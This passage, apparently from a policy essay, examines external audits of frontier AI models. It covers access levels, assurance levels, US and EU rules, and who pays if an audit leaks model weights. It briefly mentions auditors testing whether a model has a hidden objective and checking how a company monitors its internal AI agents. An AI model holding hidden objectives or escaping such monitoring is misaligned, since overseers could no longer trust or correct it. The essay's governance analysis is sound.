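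A developer needs no external evaluator if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Suppose a developer insists that every evaluator meet a security standard that costs $5 million a year, and none can afford it. The second exception would then give the developer a reason to go without an outside assessment, although it could have let an evaluator work on the developer's own secure computers. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer offered that option before accepting that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

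The code is more precise about the length of access than about its depth. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. For depth, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the code doesn't specify what each requires. A standard based on current practice can also be circular, because black-box access would be best practice if every developer offered nothing more.

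### Two scales for matching access to claims

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL) to fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels (AAL), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
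| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information | A baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
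| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Progressively fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Under the access levels, the danger of the model largely determines how deep an auditor may go. If a developer claims that a small update has made its model no better at hacking, an auditor can check this at AL1 by running the same tests on both versions. To check that the model couldn't help build a weapon even after someone fine-tuned it, she needs AL2, since Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access. To check that the model has no hidden objective, she would need AL3, though even white-box tools may not settle the question. Charnock and colleagues also suggest AL3 where privacy-preserving tools can support it, so better security would justify deeper access to a less dangerous model.

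The assurance levels are based on how sure the reader of the audit needs to be. If a company claims it monitors all its internal AI agents, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept the company's description of its monitoring system. At AAL-2, she would look for records that could contradict the description. At AAL-4, she would also have to establish that the company hadn't hidden any agents from her.

An audit can score high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor with full white-box access still can't rule out deception if she has to take the developer's word that she is examining the model customers use. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was the opposite case, with extensive company records but no access to the unreleased models. It doesn't fit any of the access levels, because each level pairs deeper model access with more information.

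The access levels are a useful shorthand but a poor basis for a legal requirement. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the most useful access depended on the question, so a rule requiring AL3 for every powerful model would sometimes expose internals that added nothing to the answer. A better rule would have the developer state its claim and specify the evidence that could disprove it, then require the least exposed access that provides this evidence. Readers could then use the assurance levels to see how much the auditor had taken on trust.

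### Proposals and gaps in American law

No US federal law gives auditors comparable access. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law:

| Proposal | Relevant provisions |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models unintentionally cause to third parties |
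| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before the release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act could still lead to deep access, because a regulator that has to approve a model can refuse until it has seen enough. The regulator would have less influence over a model the developer uses internally and never asks to release.

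Government evaluators would already have a duty of confidentiality. Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year. Most private auditors face weaker penalties, but the Act punishes disclosure by the official and does not stop a hacker who takes over her laptop.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. It doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator or give one any particular access, so a developer could apparently comply by explaining that it uses none. Developers may redact trade secrets from the published documents, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for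 five years, though the law gives auditors no right to read it.

### Who pays if an audit causes a leak

The EU's implementing regulation contains detailed rules on the experts' independence and security but none on compensation for leaks. If an expert fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end the expert's appointment, but this would not recover leaked weights. A developer seeking compensation would have to rely on general law.

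Under the EU's founding treaties, the Union must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. A company has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a causal link between the two. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Commission had passed on documents that allowed the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche to identify the former employee who had informed on it. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses, because his own carelessness had contributed to them. A court could likewise reduce a developer's compensation if poor security on its own servers had helped the thief. It is less clear whether the Union would be liable for an outside expert's actions as it is for those of its own officials.

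American law leaves similar gaps. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses a trade secret after promising by statute to protect it. That case concerned deliberate disclosure, not theft by hackers. A developer could try to sue for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the act does not cover the actions of independent contractors or many decisions that involve policy judgement. After hackers used a subcontractor's credential to reach the Office of Personnel Management's records, the government agreed in 2022 to pay $60 million and the contractor $3 million. Those claims rested on privacy law, which protects people's records but not a company's weights.

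Making an auditor pay for a leak that was her fault seems fair, but it can give her too little incentive to be careful. Suppose an auditing firm has $20 million in assets, and $1 million of extra security would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion leak from 0.2% to 0.1%. The security would prevent an average of $10 million in losses a year, so it is worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than its $20 million, so the security would save the firm itself only $20,000 a year on average. If liability were its only reason to act, the firm wouldn't spend the money.

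Insurance only partly solves this. Even with the better security, full cover would cost the firm at least $10 million a year, which few auditors could pay. A smaller policy would still be useful, because the insurer could refuse to sell it until the firm fixed obvious weaknesses. But policies may not cover theft by the attackers developers fear most. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies in its market to exclude at least the most disruptive state-backed attacks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to them.

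Each way of assigning the loss has side effects:

| Who bears the loss | Effect on security | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | An incentive to be careful, limited by what she can pay | Small auditors avoid sensitive work |
| Developer | A strong incentive to guard the systems it controls | A reason to refuse or narrow access |
| Insurer | Safeguards as a condition of cover | Audits that nobody will insure may not happen |
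| State | A reason to protect its own systems, though developers may take less care | Developers have less reason to resist |

Assigning the loss to whoever controlled the system that failed would keep most of the useful incentives. If an auditor works on the developer's computers and a thief exploits a flaw in them, the developer should bear the loss. If the auditor breaks the rules by copying activations to a personal laptop, her firm and its insurer should pay up to an agreed limit. If a regulator insists on holding the weights itself, the state should pay for a theft from its servers, since facing a $10 billion claim would make the regulator think harder about whether it needs a copy.

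This approach depends on knowing where the leak occurred. Nobody can tell from stolen weights which person with access let the thief in, and each party has a reason to blame another. The switched-off logs would make such disputes harder to resolve. Developers and auditors could agree before the audit on what to record, and leave sealed records with a third party who would open them only after a suspected theft.

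Minimum security requirements are more reliable than liability for a firm with few assets, because they take effect before anything goes wrong. The firm in the example would have to spend the $1 million or lose the right to do the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it. They would also protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice from lawsuits, as long as this doesn't leave a liability gap. There would be a gap if the law shielded a careful auditor and her contract freed the developer from responsibility. Someone harmed by the stolen model could then recover nothing from either.

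Outsiders harmed by a leak are in a weak legal position. If a criminal uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, the hospital can sue him only if someone finds him. To win damages from the developer or auditor, it would have to persuade a court that they owed it a duty to prevent the theft. The liability in the SAFE AI Act draft might not help, since it concerns models' unintended actions and the stolen model would be following the thief's instructions.

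### Appeals against a request

The EU regulation lets a developer object to an expert's independence or qualifications. The Commission considers any contracts an expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against METR and Apollo, the auditors with the most relevant experience. A developer can also ask for more time, but the regulation provides no separate procedure for disputing the depth of access. The developer would have to challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, where cases often take more than a year.

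Filing the case doesn't suspend the decision unless a judge orders a suspension. If suspension were automatic, developers would have an incentive to appeal every request, since a model could be obsolete before the court ruled. But if a developer has to hand over a copy of the model before winning the case, the judgment can't undo the exposure. A court could avoid both problems by ordering immediate access on the developer's premises and deciding later whether the Commission needs anything more. The evaluation could then start on time, and only the handover of a copy would be delayed.

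Auditors who work for a developer under the Code of Practice have no comparable right of appeal if the developer offers them too little access. They can complain to the AI Office, which may ask the developer for an explanation or begin its own evaluation. The threat of such an evaluation gives private auditors some bargaining power, which will weaken if the Commission never carries one out.
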